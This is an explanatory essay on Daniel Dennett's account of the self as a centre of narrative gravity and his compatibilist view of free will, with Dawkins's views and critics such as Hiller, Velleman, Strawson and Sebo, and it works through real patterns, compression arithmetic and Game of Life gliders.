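# Dennett and Dawkins on the Self and Free Will

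## What the self and free will are supposed to explain

People explain one another's conduct by appealing to a self, the one who acted, and to free will, the control that made the act up to them. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher, and Richard Dawkins (born 1941), a British evolutionary biologist, both wanted to explain human beings without appealing to a soul or to exceptions to physical causation. Dennett held that a self is an abstraction, comparable to a centre of gravity, and that free will is real. Dawkins described bodies as vehicles that genes build, and in 2006 he called blame and responsibility part of a "useful fiction". Critics complain that such accounts explain away the self and free will.

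A woman finds a wallet on a bus with sixty pounds and a driving licence inside. After work she goes to the address on the licence and returns the wallet with the cash still in it. The owner later tells a neighbour that the woman had returned it freely. In saying this, the owner is explaining who acted, why she acted, and why she deserves credit.

Parts of that explanation no longer apply if the story changes a little. If the wallet had slipped from her coat as she passed the house, the owner would have it back, but nobody would have returned it. If a police officer had watched her pocket it and marched her to the door, she would have handed it over out of fear, and the owner would have little reason to thank her. The case is harder if her parents were so scrupulous that keeping the money never crossed her mind. Most people would still praise her, but she did not choose her parents, and some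 philosophers think this should trouble anyone who praises her.

The self, then, is whatever people take to own a person's experiences, persist through her life and author her acts. The person who felt a twinge at the photograph on the licence is the same one who had the wallet at noon and rang the bell at six, and she decided to ring it. Free will is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as a significant kind of control over one's actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it more specifically as the control people need to be responsible for what they do. The same entry notes that writers use "moral responsibility" in different and incompatible ways, and much of the disagreement about free will starts there. Free will may also matter for more than responsibility. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy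 entry also ties it to the credit people earn for their accomplishments, their dignity, and the value of love and friendship.

These definitions describe the roles that the self and free will are supposed to play, but leave open what plays them and whether anything does. In this sense both are explanatory constructs. People posit them to organise and predict what we observe, whether or not they exist in any further sense.

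### The positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will* defines it as the view that a complete description of the past and the laws entails every future event. If determinism is true, it followed from the state of the world a thousand years before the woman's birth that she would ring that bell at six o'clock. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, uses a looser definition, that everything that happens has causes. This is looser because a cause might only make its effect likely. The stricter definition seems to threaten free will because it leaves the woman only one possible future.

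Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. Libertarians (unrelated to the political party) are incompatibilists who believe we have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Some look to quantum physics for events that are not determined. Others propose that an agent can cause a choice without any event in the agent's history causing it. Dennett reports that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm conceded this would make every free choice a little miracle. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and conclude that we do not have free will.

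Free will sceptics often reach a similar conclusion without relying on physics. They deny that anyone has the control required for basic desert, which means deserving praise or blame just for what one did, apart from any good consequences of praising or blaming. Thanking the woman may encourage her and other people who find wallets, but if she deserves thanks in this basic sense, she deserves them even if they do no good to anyone. *Just Deserts* (Dennett and Caruso, 2021), a book-length debate between Dennett and the sceptic Gregg Caruso, gives the sceptic's reason, which is that people's characters and actions come, in the end, from things they had no control over. A random event in the brain is as much beyond our control as the distant past, so the sceptic's argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*,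 define scepticism more broadly, to include any view that takes seriously the possibility that people lack this control.

Most philosophers are compatibilists. The latest figures are in PhilPapers' *Free will*, which reports how 1,758 academic philosophers answered one question in an autumn 2020 survey. The organisers asked the same question in 2009 of a narrower group of departments, and they also calculated the 2020 results for comparable departments alone.

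| Accept or lean towards | 2020, all respondents | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

In comparable departments, compatibilism gained almost four points and the other two views both lost ground. The two figures of 59 per cent don't show this change because the sample was wider.

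Dennett quotes the 2009 figures against Harris, a neuroscientist and writer who wants people to give up the idea of free will, and against the scientists who agree with him. He remarks that almost nine out of ten philosophers reject their position. This is a bit strong, because it counts every answer other than "no free will" as rejection, including those of people who were undecided or found the question too unclear to answer. About 73 per cent in 2009 picked compatibilism or libertarianism. A more basic problem is that PhilPapers offered the labels without defining free will, so a philosopher who thinks the woman acted freely but doubts that anyone has basic desert could honestly tick "compatibilism". Also, fewer than one in four of the invited philosophers completed the 2020 survey.

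### Abstracta and illata

Nobody has seen a self, and unseen things can exist in more than one way. Dennett borrowed a distinction that Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, drew in the 1930s. An abstractum is an item that a theory defines and that we calculate from other things. An illatum (plural illata) is a concrete item that we infer from evidence but have not observed.

Dennett's favourite example of an abstract object is the centre of gravity. Suppose a very light 90-centimetre rod has a two-kilogram weight at one end and a one-kilogram weight at the other. Its centre of gravity is the sum of each weight's position multiplied by its mass, divided by the total mass. This gives a point 30 centimetres from the heavier weight, where the rod will balance on a finger. There is nothing special at that point, and a hoop's centre of gravity lies in empty air. Dennett points out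 in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* that a centre of gravity has no mass or colour, only a location. It can still explain things. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, the answer that its centre of gravity is low is as good an explanation as the answer that somebody nailed it to the table.

An atom is an illatum. Nobody in 1850 had seen one, but chemists had found that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and small particles would explain why. Dennett uses an iron atom to show how an illatum differs from a calculated point such as a centre of gravity. In his example, the centre of gravity of a machine full of turning gears happens to follow exactly the same path as one iron atom in its crankshaft. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the centre of gravity *is* that atom, because a calculated point cannot be a piece of iron.

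Peijnenburg (1999), in *Are There Mental Entities?*, explains that Reichenbach told abstracta from illata by how statements about the unseen item relate to statements about things we can observe. For an abstractum, the two are equivalent. "The species of wallabies has its home in Australia" is true exactly when all wallabies descend from ancestors that lived in Australia, so anyone who knows all about the individual wallabies knows all about the species. For an illatum, the connection is only probable. Reichenbach imagined birds that cast shadows on the ground and on a screen. We can infer the birds from the shadows, but something else could have cast them. The birds also exist independently of the shadows and could be there without casting any.

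So there is a fact to discover about whether birds and atoms really exist, but Reichenbach thought that whether abstracta exist is a matter of convention. We would probably say that a family's furniture exists and that the height of a mountain does not, and no discovery about chairs or mountains could prove us wrong.

The sorting can change as science does. The physicist Ernst Mach still insisted that "atom" was shorthand for relations among ordinary bodies, in effect an abstractum, when most of his colleagues had come to treat atoms as particles in their own right. Some items also fit neither category neatly. Dennett suggested in the 1980s that psychology should split into an abstract theory of beliefs and desires and a science of the brain's actual machinery. Peijnenburg objects that this split loses what is interesting about beliefs and desires, which is that they are a mixture of the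 two. A similar worry might apply to selves, if we expect a self to be partly a tool for calculation and partly actual machinery.

### What can happen to a construct

Scientists drop some constructs as science advances, but not others. Phlogiston is the standard example of one they dropped. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier and others showed that burning takes up oxygen instead, that metals get heavier as they burn, and that no such substance leaves the fire. Chemists still accepted that things burn, but they stopped using the word "phlogiston" except when discussing history.

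Genes, by contrast, were proposed to explain heredity and later identified physically. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors in the 1860s from counts of pea plants, without knowing what they were. The word "gene" was introduced in 1909, when their physical nature was still unknown. By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists had identified genes with stretches of DNA. They still disagree about where some genes begin and end, but nobody proposes to abandon the concept.

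Physicists still use the centre of gravity as an abstraction, though they never found it inside anything or expected to. In Reichenbach's terms, phlogiston and genes were both proposed as illata, which a search could find or fail to find. The centre of gravity is an abstractum, and no search of that kind bears on it. If the self is an illatum, a brain scientist who looks everywhere and finds no self has found evidence against it. Dennett believed that the self is an abstractum and that the search was therefore misconceived from the start.

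Everyone can see a sunset, but people used to think it happened because the sun went round the earth. Dennett observes that when they learned otherwise, they did not decide that there was no such thing as the sun. They went on talking about sunsets, with a better idea of what a sunset is. He thinks that if the popular notion of free will is muddled, it should likewise be corrected, as scientists have already corrected the popular notions of mind and colour.

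Eliminativism about a term is the view that it refers to nothing and should be abandoned, as "phlogiston" was. Revisionism is the view that the term refers to something real whose nature differs from what people supposed.

How far the sunset comparison helps Dennett depends on how a word gets its reference. People could be wrong about nearly everything to do with the sun and still mean the sun, because they could point to it. Chemists could identify phlogiston only by its supposed role in burning, so when nothing turned out to play that role, the word referred to nothing. Free will seems to resemble both. We can point to the difference between the woman who returned the wallet unprompted and the woman who had a police officer at her elbow, and no discovery about physics will abolish that difference. But a sceptic can reply that free will was also supposed to make people truly deserving of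 praise and blame, and that this difference doesn't do that. On this view, the woman's unforced honesty is real but is no more evidence of free will than fire is of phlogiston. Dennett says his quarrel with Harris comes down to who gets to decide how to use the term. This understates the disagreement, because if basic desert is what justifies some punishments, much more than vocabulary depends on whether anyone has it.

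### Dennett, Dawkins and the word "eliminativist"

Dennett taught at Tufts University from 1971, and his memoir *Daniel Dennett* describes him as a cross between the philosophers W. V. Quine and Gilbert Ryle, with some cognitive science added. His main writings on the self are the essay on narrative gravity and *Consciousness Explained* (1991). His main writings on free will are *Elbow Room* (1984), *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and the debate with Caruso. Dawkins, who taught at Oxford, set out his view of genes and bodies in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). His remarks on blame are much briefer, and the main one is the short essay of 2006. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced Dennett to Dawkins's writing around 1980, and Dennett recalls becoming addicted to evolutionary theory. He says he could not have written *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) without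 the help of Dawkins and other evolutionists.

Critics have called Dennett an eliminativist, and his description of the self as a "theorist's fiction" gave them some encouragement. He rejected the label. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) complains that philosophers recognize only two positions on beliefs, realism and "eliminative materialism", which denies that beliefs exist. He called his own position "mild realism". That paper is about beliefs, and extending its point to selves requires a further argument. Dennett himself came close to applying the eliminativist label to Dawkins. He put Dawkins last in a list of eminent scientists who regard free will as a confused idea and an obstacle to social reform, but added that Dawkins does so only "when he's not thinking carefully".

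## The self as a centre of narrative gravity

Dennett first gave his account of the self in remarks at a symposium in Houston in 1983, and the essay that grew out of them appeared in its best-known form in 1992. He starts from the centre of gravity because it is a useful abstraction that puzzles nobody. Anyone who has leaned back in a chair has a feel for when it will tip over, which happens when its centre of gravity passes beyond the legs it is resting on. People can also move a centre of gravity, for example by pouring water out of a jug. Sticking bubble gum on the jug's handle makes the point jump to a new place without passing through the places in between, which no physical object could do.

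Dennett calls the centre of gravity a "theorist's fiction", but he does not mean this as a criticism. It has a history, which people can affect, but it has only the properties that the theory gives it. Identifying it with the iron atom in the crankshaft would be a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as if it were another. If a mechanic unscrewed one of the gears, the centre of gravity would move while the atom stayed where it was.

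Dennett claims that a self is an abstract object too. A physicist can predict what a chair will do more easily by working out its centre of gravity. An anthropologist interprets people, who are more complicated than chairs, and finds it helps to suppose that each of them has a self. People also have to interpret themselves, which Dennett thinks is at least as hard. Selves have rough locations, so three people on a park bench make three selves in a row, but no brain cell is the self. In *Artifactual selves*, a much later reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, Dennett (2016) compared the self to the Equator, dollars, poems and software. These depend on material things but are not made of material themselves, and he did not think any of them was an illusion.

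### Holmes's mole

Since selves are much more complicated than centres of gravity, Dennett also compares them with characters in novels. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked whether Sherlock Holmes had three nostrils. The answer is no, because although Conan Doyle never gives the number, readers may assume that Holmes had a normal nose unless the stories suggest otherwise. But there is no fact of the matter about whether Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because the stories don't say and readers can't reasonably infer an answer from them. Aristotle either had such a mole or did not, though nobody will ever find out which. The principle of bivalence, which says that every such question has a yes or no answer, holds for real people and for atoms but fails for fictional characters.

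Dennett says that centres of gravity are like Holmes in this respect, but this is only partly true. It makes no sense to ask what colour a centre of gravity is, but its location is as definite as the masses of the object's parts, and nobody can change it by telling a different story. The facts about Holmes, by contrast, depend on what Conan Doyle wrote. Several of Dennett's critics are in effect asking whether a self is more like a centre of gravity or more like Holmes.

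### Gilbert

One objection to Dennett's view is that selves can't all be fictions if it takes a real self to invent a fictional one, as Herman Melville invented Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*. Dennett answers with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels. Its designers have given it a large stock of information and some partly random ways of starting a story, but they have not planned any particular novel. When they switch it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what looks like Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious. The designers did not invent Gilbert, so if the stipulation is allowed, a fictional self has come from a process with no selves in it.

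Dennett then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. The story it prints now matches what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes an attack by somebody who looks like you. When the robot is locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and after you let it out, it sends a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett says the computer still doesn't know that it is creating a character, and that your brain doesn't know what it is doing either. But anyone can now use Gilbert to keep track of the robot. The robot also interprets itself, since the story is its own account of what it does.

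Dennett had to ask his readers to imagine a machine that could write a passable novel. Language models can now do this, and *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) aims higher, as its title indicates. These models show that a machine can produce a convincing first-person character that none of its designers planned. But they learned to write from human authors, so they don't show that a machine can do this without help from selves. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared a model trained on Wikipedia with one whose training also included novels. About half of the first model's output sounded like a gentleman scientist and the rest like a database of popular culture. The second model wrote in many different voices, and about a quarter of its output narrated characters' thoughts or actions. Dennett stipulated that his machine was not conscious, and the existence of language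 models doesn't settle whether a novel-writing machine is conscious.

### Rewriting Rabbit

When Dennett wrote the essay, John Updike had published three novels about Rabbit Angstrom, a former basketball player. Dennett imagines that some readers send Updike a list of questions about Rabbit's early days and ask for another novel to answer them. They are asking him to make up the answers, not to reveal secrets or do research as a biographer would. What he makes up will settle matters about young Rabbit that were unsettled before.

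Dennett thinks that people treat one another, and themselves, in much the same way. They can't undo the parts of their past that are already definite, but they become more definite as they respond to events, and they reinterpret their memories. Suppose someone asks the woman who returned the wallet whether she did it out of kindness or because she would have felt like a thief. Perhaps both thoughts crossed her mind and neither was decisive. If she says she couldn't have lived with herself, and goes on thinking of herself that way, she has settled something about her character that was open when she rang the bell.

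Updike might also forget what he wrote the first time and put Rabbit in two places at once. It would be silly to ask which version was true. But readers dislike contradictions even in fiction, and Dennett says they usually resolve them by splitting the character, in this case into an Early Young Rabbit and a Late Young Rabbit.

He thinks something similar occasionally happens to real people. His examples are two case histories of multiple personality disorder (now called dissociative identity disorder), *The Three Faces of Eve* (1957) and *Sybil* (1973). Some psychotherapists suggested to him that Sybil had only one self when she began therapy, and that she and her therapist innocently made up the others together. On this view Sybil was the novel-writing machine and the therapist was an eager reader. Dennett came to think this too sceptical. He accepted that therapy probably explains the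 dozens of characters that some patients develop, but saw good evidence that in some cases two, three or four selves had formed before any therapist got involved. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since on his account a person has two selves if their behaviour makes much better sense when organised around two imaginary points than around one.

To explain why people tell such stories, Dennett adapts an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, which he admits is speculative. In this account, our ancestors got into the habit of asking for help when they were stuck and answering when others asked. One day somebody asked a question when nobody else was around, heard it, and found himself answering. One part of his brain had the problem and another had the solution, and the sound of his voice connected them. Later people learned to do this silently, which was quicker and kept eavesdroppers from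 hearing, and the habit became conscious verbal thought. Dennett takes research on patients with surgically divided brains as a sign that normal minds are also collections of partly separate systems. Even if all this is right, it doesn't fully explain why people tell stories about themselves, since they could solve problems by talking to themselves without ever composing an autobiography.

If Dennett's account is correct, some questions about a self have no answer, a self can be partly rewritten, and one body can have more than one self. These claims are hard to test. A question with no answer is hard to tell from one that nobody has answered yet. Someone who thinks the self is a piece of brain machinery could also allow for two such pieces in one head. The claim about rewriting distinguishes the two views more clearly, because reinterpreting a machine does not ordinarily change it.

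### Who tells the story, and to whom

Dennett says we are all "virtuoso novelists" who try to make our material "cohere into a single good story". By "we" he has to mean human beings or their brains, because on his account selves come out of the storytelling. He accepts this in *Consciousness Explained*, where he writes of our tales that for the most part "we don't spin them; they spin us".

Avram Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, doubts that stories can create a single self. He describes a novel whose heroine grows up on a farm, studies in the city and travels abroad. Halfway through, readers learn that she is really two women with the same name. In another book, which seems to be a novel about a man called Derek, an afterword explains that it is a set of short stories about unrelated Dereks. In both books, the pages before the reveal could have been exactly the same if they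 had been about one person. Hiller concludes that a character's unity comes from the storyteller's intentions, or perhaps from the reader, and is not in the text.

*Identity Problems for Narrative Selves*, a fuller version of the argument, accepts Dennett's claim that something without a self can tell a story, but doubts that such a storyteller could intend to write about the same self throughout. Someone who writes "the sun" in different chapters can mean the same thing each time because there is a sun to refer to, but on Dennett's view no self exists beforehand for the storyteller to refer to.

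Part of the answer is that Gilbert's story is attached to a robot. If only one robot got locked in the closet and hit with the bat, no afterword can reveal that there were several. But this only establishes that there was one body, and Hiller points out that Eve had one body too. For the rest of the answer, Dennett can appeal to interpretation. Readers of the farm novel replace one heroine with two when that makes better sense of the book, and Dennett would have us treat a divided patient the same way, whatever anybody intended. He could also say that a brain can have intentions without containing a self, because he attributes beliefs and aims to any system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

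Another of Hiller's arguments is harder to answer. We assume that Holmes had two nostrils because people normally do. If Dennett is right that real people are disunified, we should fill in the gaps in a life story accordingly, and the character will be as disunified as the person. We could stipulate that the character is unified, but then we might as well stipulate that we are unified ourselves, without appealing to stories. Dennett can best reply that readers fill in gaps with what they believe about people, and most of them believe that people are unified. Hiller agrees that readers naturally take a story about a human being to be about a self, and infers that readers supply the unity. But Dennett can accept this, since he says that a self is something interpreters posit. I think Hiller's examples refute the idea that a text can create a self by itself, which Dennett sometimes seems to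 suggest but does not need.

The philosopher Richard Menary points out that people normally tell stories to someone who can answer back, and that children's ability to tell them seems to develop out of conversation. This fits Dennett's account, in which he imagines that our ancestors talked to other people before they talked to themselves. *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves* quotes a blunt objection from Menary. A cricket ball hit him on the arm at 85 miles an hour, and he thinks it sounds wrong to attribute the pain to a collection of narratives. Dennett can reply that the ball hurt a human being, who told the story afterwards. This reply leaves open whether the pain already belonged to a minimal self, the first-person character that some philosophers think experience has before anyone tells a story about it.

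### Acting to fit the story

J. David Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, accepts most of Dennett's account but thinks Gilbert is real. In the chapter "The Self as Narrator", he points out that Dennett's robot only reports what has already happened to it. A robot clever enough to send a thank-you note should also be able to say "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door", and then go in because it said it would. Its story would then shape its life as well as the other way round.

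Velleman argues that to explain multiple personality, Dennett needs the idea that people try to keep what they do consistent with what they say about themselves. Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had suggested that different systems in the patient's brain take control of speech at different times, so that listeners hear what seem to be different selves. But these patients reportedly also change their walk, their handwriting and their projects. Without this effort at consistency, the brain's systems would act independently, and one might control the feet while another controlled the mouth, so that the patient walked like one personality while talking like another.

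Ordinary people do this too. Someone pottering about the office says "I'm going home" to get herself out of the door, and someone hovering over a dish of sweets says "No, I won't" to stop himself. Velleman also cites a 1987 study of voting. The share of people who predicted that they would vote was far higher than the average turnout, and those who predicted it did vote at a higher rate than average. He infers that some voted because they had said they would. The comparison as he gives it doesn't establish this, since people who were going to vote anyway would also have predicted it. He cites other experiments that are more relevant. In one, shy people stopped acting shyly after researchers led them to attribute their anxiety to something other than shyness.

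Velleman gives Gilbert a choice. One of the robot's programs is sending it to the supply closet for batteries, and another is sending it to the library for a book that a professor wants. Neither is much stronger than the other. If the robot says "I'm heading for the library", its tendency to live up to its story will be enough to send it there, and the same goes for the closet. The part of it that composes the story can therefore make either ending true, and it picks the one that makes more sense given the story so far. Velleman regards this as deciding for a reason, and thinks it gives Gilbert as much free will as a human being has. On his view, the self is the narrator. Gilbert's story is made up, but it is also true, because it describes someone who makes up his story and acts it out.

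In a 1967 lecture, the Italian writer Italo Calvino called a writer's personality "the product and the instrument of the writing process", as *The question of AI authorship* (2026) recounts. His description combines Dennett's emphasis on the product with Velleman's emphasis on the instrument.

Dennett could accept nearly all of Velleman's additions without giving up his conclusion. Before a cargo plane takes off, the crew calculate its centre of gravity and move the load if the centre is too far back. The calculation affects what they do, but the centre of gravity is still an abstraction. In the same way, a person's description of herself can affect her behaviour while the self it describes remains abstract. Velleman himself notes that Dennett sometimes shifts from discussing the self to discussing a person's model of it. Dennett could add that the narrator isn't much of a central controller.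 By Velleman's own account it can't override a strong need for batteries, so it resembles a committee member with a casting vote. We would need experiments to find out whether human brains contain a single narrator of this kind, since the robot example can't show this.

### People without stories

Velleman doubts that anyone's life forms the single good story that Dennett describes. He remembers cutting his finger with a pocketknife in 1959, and he is the same person who is typing the letter "a" as he writes, but no story connects the two events. In *Against Narrativity*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson (2004) goes further and argues that some people do not experience their lives as stories.

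Strawson divides people into Diachronics, who feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future, and Episodics, who don't. He is an Episodic. He remembers the water rushing up to meet him as he fell out of a boat, and knows that this happened to the human being he is, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is aware of now. He says he has "absolutely no sense" of his life as a narrative. He takes Dennett to claim that we all feel that our selves persist, look for a pattern in our lives, tell them as stories and unconsciously alter the facts. Strawson thinks he does none of these things, though he admits that he might be altering the facts without noticing.

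Strawson's evidence consists mainly of his own experience and that of writers such as Montaigne and Goronwy Rees, who said that he had never had the sensation of being a continuous personality. We can't infer from this how common Episodics are, but Dennett said that we are *all* novelists, so a few honest exceptions would refute him. Strawson imagines an opponent who insists that Strawson has a story too but is unconscious of it, and he calls the result a stand-off. The opponent's position seems weaker unless there is some way to detect the unconscious story, because otherwise nothing Strawson could report would count against it.

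One of Strawson's own footnotes contains a better reply. It observes that Dennett is talking about a story of who we are, rather than of our lives. Strawson says he has a perfectly good grasp of his own personality, so he may have a character without a life story, and perhaps that is all Dennett requires. Nor does Strawson have to tell the story himself, just as a chair doesn't have to calculate its own centre of gravity. If other people can make sense of him by positing a self, he has one in Dennett's sense. Leuenberger's *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self* takes a position between Dennett's and Strawson's, giving narrative a special role only in the selves of people who narrate. Dennett could accept that, but each such concession reduces the role of narrative in his account.

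### Psychology instead of narrative

Jeff Sebo, in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, proposes to do without narrative. He argues that Dennett treats two characters as one: the character an observer posits to make sense of what a person actually does, and the character the person creates in telling her own story. To show how much the two can differ, Sebo adapts an example from the philosopher Marya Schechtman, in which a man named Tim sincerely believes that he is a loving brother but punches his brother in the face. It would be absurd to explain the punch by saying that the hero of Tim's life story is a loving brother. This problem doesn't arise for physical centres of gravity, because a person can't raise his own by convincing himself that his head weighs 100 pounds.

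Sebo's alternative is a centre of *psychological* gravity, a simple set of attitudes and habits in the middle of the changing ones a person really has. Suppose someone spends half her time among religious friends, when she thinks it 60 per cent likely that God exists, and half among atheists, when she thinks it 40 per cent likely. Her centre of psychological gravity includes the average of these, a belief that God's existence is 50 per cent likely. She has such a centre whether or not she thinks about it, and she can be wrong about where it is. A patient with several personalities has a centre for each, as an engineer might calculate separate centres of gravity for parts of a machine that move independently.

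This restores the link with physics, but averages can mislead. Sebo acknowledges that the woman in the example may never think the chances are exactly even, but replies that the simplification is accurate enough for most everyday purposes. That seems right for small fluctuations but doubtful for large ones. Someone who is fearless with friends and terrified of strangers is moderately brave on average, but that average predicts her behaviour badly with either group. A short story about why strangers frighten her would predict it better. It is also unclear how to average things that have no common scale, such as a wish to become a monk and a wish to join the army.

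Dennett can answer the objection about Tim. In the 1992 essay, he counts selves by asking for "the best hermeneutical story we can tell" about an individual, where "hermeneutical" means interpretive. Tim's own version is a poor attempt at that story. The best version, which his brother might be in a better position to tell, has a hostile man at the centre. Sebo even notes that for someone like Dennett, who treats beliefs and desires as abstracta too, a centre of psychological gravity would also come from interpreting what people do.

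If Dennett takes this way out, he must give up some of the freedom that the comparison with Rabbit seemed to offer. Updike can make Rabbit brave by writing that he was. Sebo allows that a man who thinks of himself as a great artist may work at it for years and become one, but then it is the work that changes him. Velleman's robot similarly has to go to the library before its story comes true. The woman on the bus can tell herself that she is honest, which may help her hand in the next wallet, but if she keeps it, the best story about her will have to include that.

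## When a useful fiction counts as real

Dennett needs some interpretations of a person to be better than others for reasons beyond taste. He used prediction as the standard, developing it for beliefs and desires with a chess computer as his main example. Applying it to selves takes some extra work.

### Predicting a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and have left a rook undefended. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. You could take the physical stance, applying the laws of nature to the machine's actual state and tracing every current until you arrive at a move. You could take the design stance, ignoring the wiring and following the program's instructions, assuming that each part does its job. Or you could take the intentional stance, treating the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and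 knows the rules and the position. You would then ask what a good player would do, and expect to lose the rook.

If the program plays badly and misses the rook, you will predict the wrong move from the intentional stance but not from the design stance. If a chip burns out, both stances will fail, because only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. For most other purposes the physical stance is impractical, since a computer has far too many parts to trace. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex even for their designers to follow, so an opponent could predict their moves only by asking which was best. We predict what animals will do the same way. When a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go toward the cheese.

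Dennett thought it made no difference to these predictions whether the computer really had beliefs. You could call the beliefs "Intentional whatnots" and expect the same moves. He also said that the choice of stance was a practical matter, and that one person could use all three, one to play against the machine, another to redesign it and the third to repair it. This sounds like instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe anything real. Biologists who call genes selfish can sound like instrumentalists too. But in "Real Patterns", twenty years later, Dennett argued that the tool could not work unless the world contained some order for it to exploit.

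### The bar-code frames

To show what he meant by order, Dennett had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which made five black squares separated by white gaps. The program also added random noise, from 1 per cent in the clearest frame to 50 per cent in the worst. The noise figure must be the chance that the program flipped each dot, because Dennett reports that at 50 per cent the squares were impossible to see. If the program had instead replaced half the dots with random ones, three-quarters of the dots would still have been right.

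You could send somebody a frame by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). For the clearest frame, a quicker message is "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can find that description. He based this test on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that cannot be specified by anything much shorter than itself.

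It takes about 10 bits to give the position of one flipped dot among 900. That is cheap for nine exceptions, but at 10 per cent noise there are about ninety, and the list of exceptions would be as long as the full listing. A better code uses the fact that flipped dots are rarer than unflipped ones. If the program flips each dot with probability p, the lowest average cost of recording the flips is 900 × H(p) bits, where

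H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

At 10 per cent noise, the two terms are 0.332 and 0.137. They add up to 0.469 bits per dot, or 422 bits for the frame.

| Noise | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe the squares, so the real savings are a little smaller. At 33 per cent noise, a sender who needs more than 77 bits for the description has saved nothing, and the number needed depends on the language the sender uses. But Dennett regards a frame as a window on a larger supply of data. The saving grows to about 770 bits over ten such frames, and the sender has to describe the squares only once.

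Dennett points out that calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter would not work as a general system. Such a system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and the longest names would take 900 bits.

People can also miss a pattern that is there. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. He scores each one by adding its length to the number of digits it gets wrong. The lowest-scoring description, 01101111 written twice, gets two digits wrong and scores 10. The string is actually 01101110 written twice, a description that would score 8. That better pattern was in the string whether or not anybody mentioned it, which is the sense in which Dennett thinks patterns are real.

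### Gliders

Dennett's next example, which he uses again in his account of free will, is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off.

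A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell down and one cell across. Anyone who knows this can work out in their head that after 400 ticks an undisturbed glider will be 100 cells down and 100 across. Getting the same answer by applying the rule to every cell in a 110-by-110 square would take 4.84 million updates. Yet the glider travels without any cell moving. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, the philosopher of science James Ladyman observes that a glider soon has no cells in common with its earlier self, so it persists only as a structure.

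Gliders fit Dennett's test less neatly than the black squares do. The shortest complete description of a Life game is usually its starting position plus the rule, neither of which mentions gliders. The idea of a glider mainly saves computation. Ladyman and Don Ross allowed for this in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Under their definition, a real pattern has to support predictions about new cases, and no shallower pattern may support the same predictions. It also needs an encoding with less "logical depth" than the full listing, which roughly means that a computer needs fewer steps to work it out. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) quotes and criticises this definition.

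Predicting from a higher-level description can take far less computation. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a Life pattern that contained a general-purpose computer and could copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess, and someone who realised it was doing so could predict what the cells would do next by looking for the best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might hit the machine.

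### What a self compresses

To apply the test to selves, we need to decide what the data are, what a self helps us to predict, and how many errors we will accept. Suppose somebody follows the woman who returned the wallet and records 900 occasions on which she could have cheated or lied. If she did so on 10 per cent of them, unpredictably, the record resembles a frame with 10 per cent noise. Describing it as "She is honest, with the following exceptions" takes about 422 bits, compared with 900 for listing what she did each time. We can also use that description to predict what she will do next, if we allow for one error in ten.

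But a record of 900 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten would compress just as well, and nobody thinks a coin has a self. The woman's honesty is a real pattern, but it is only one trait, and a self has to tie many traits together over time. Suppose she promises on Monday to help a friend move house. On Saturday she remembers and turns up, and she would have been ashamed to forget. If we treated her as a new agent every morning, we would have to list Saturday's memory and effort as separate facts that happened to fit Monday's promise. Treating her as one person makes the record shorter and lets the friend count on her.

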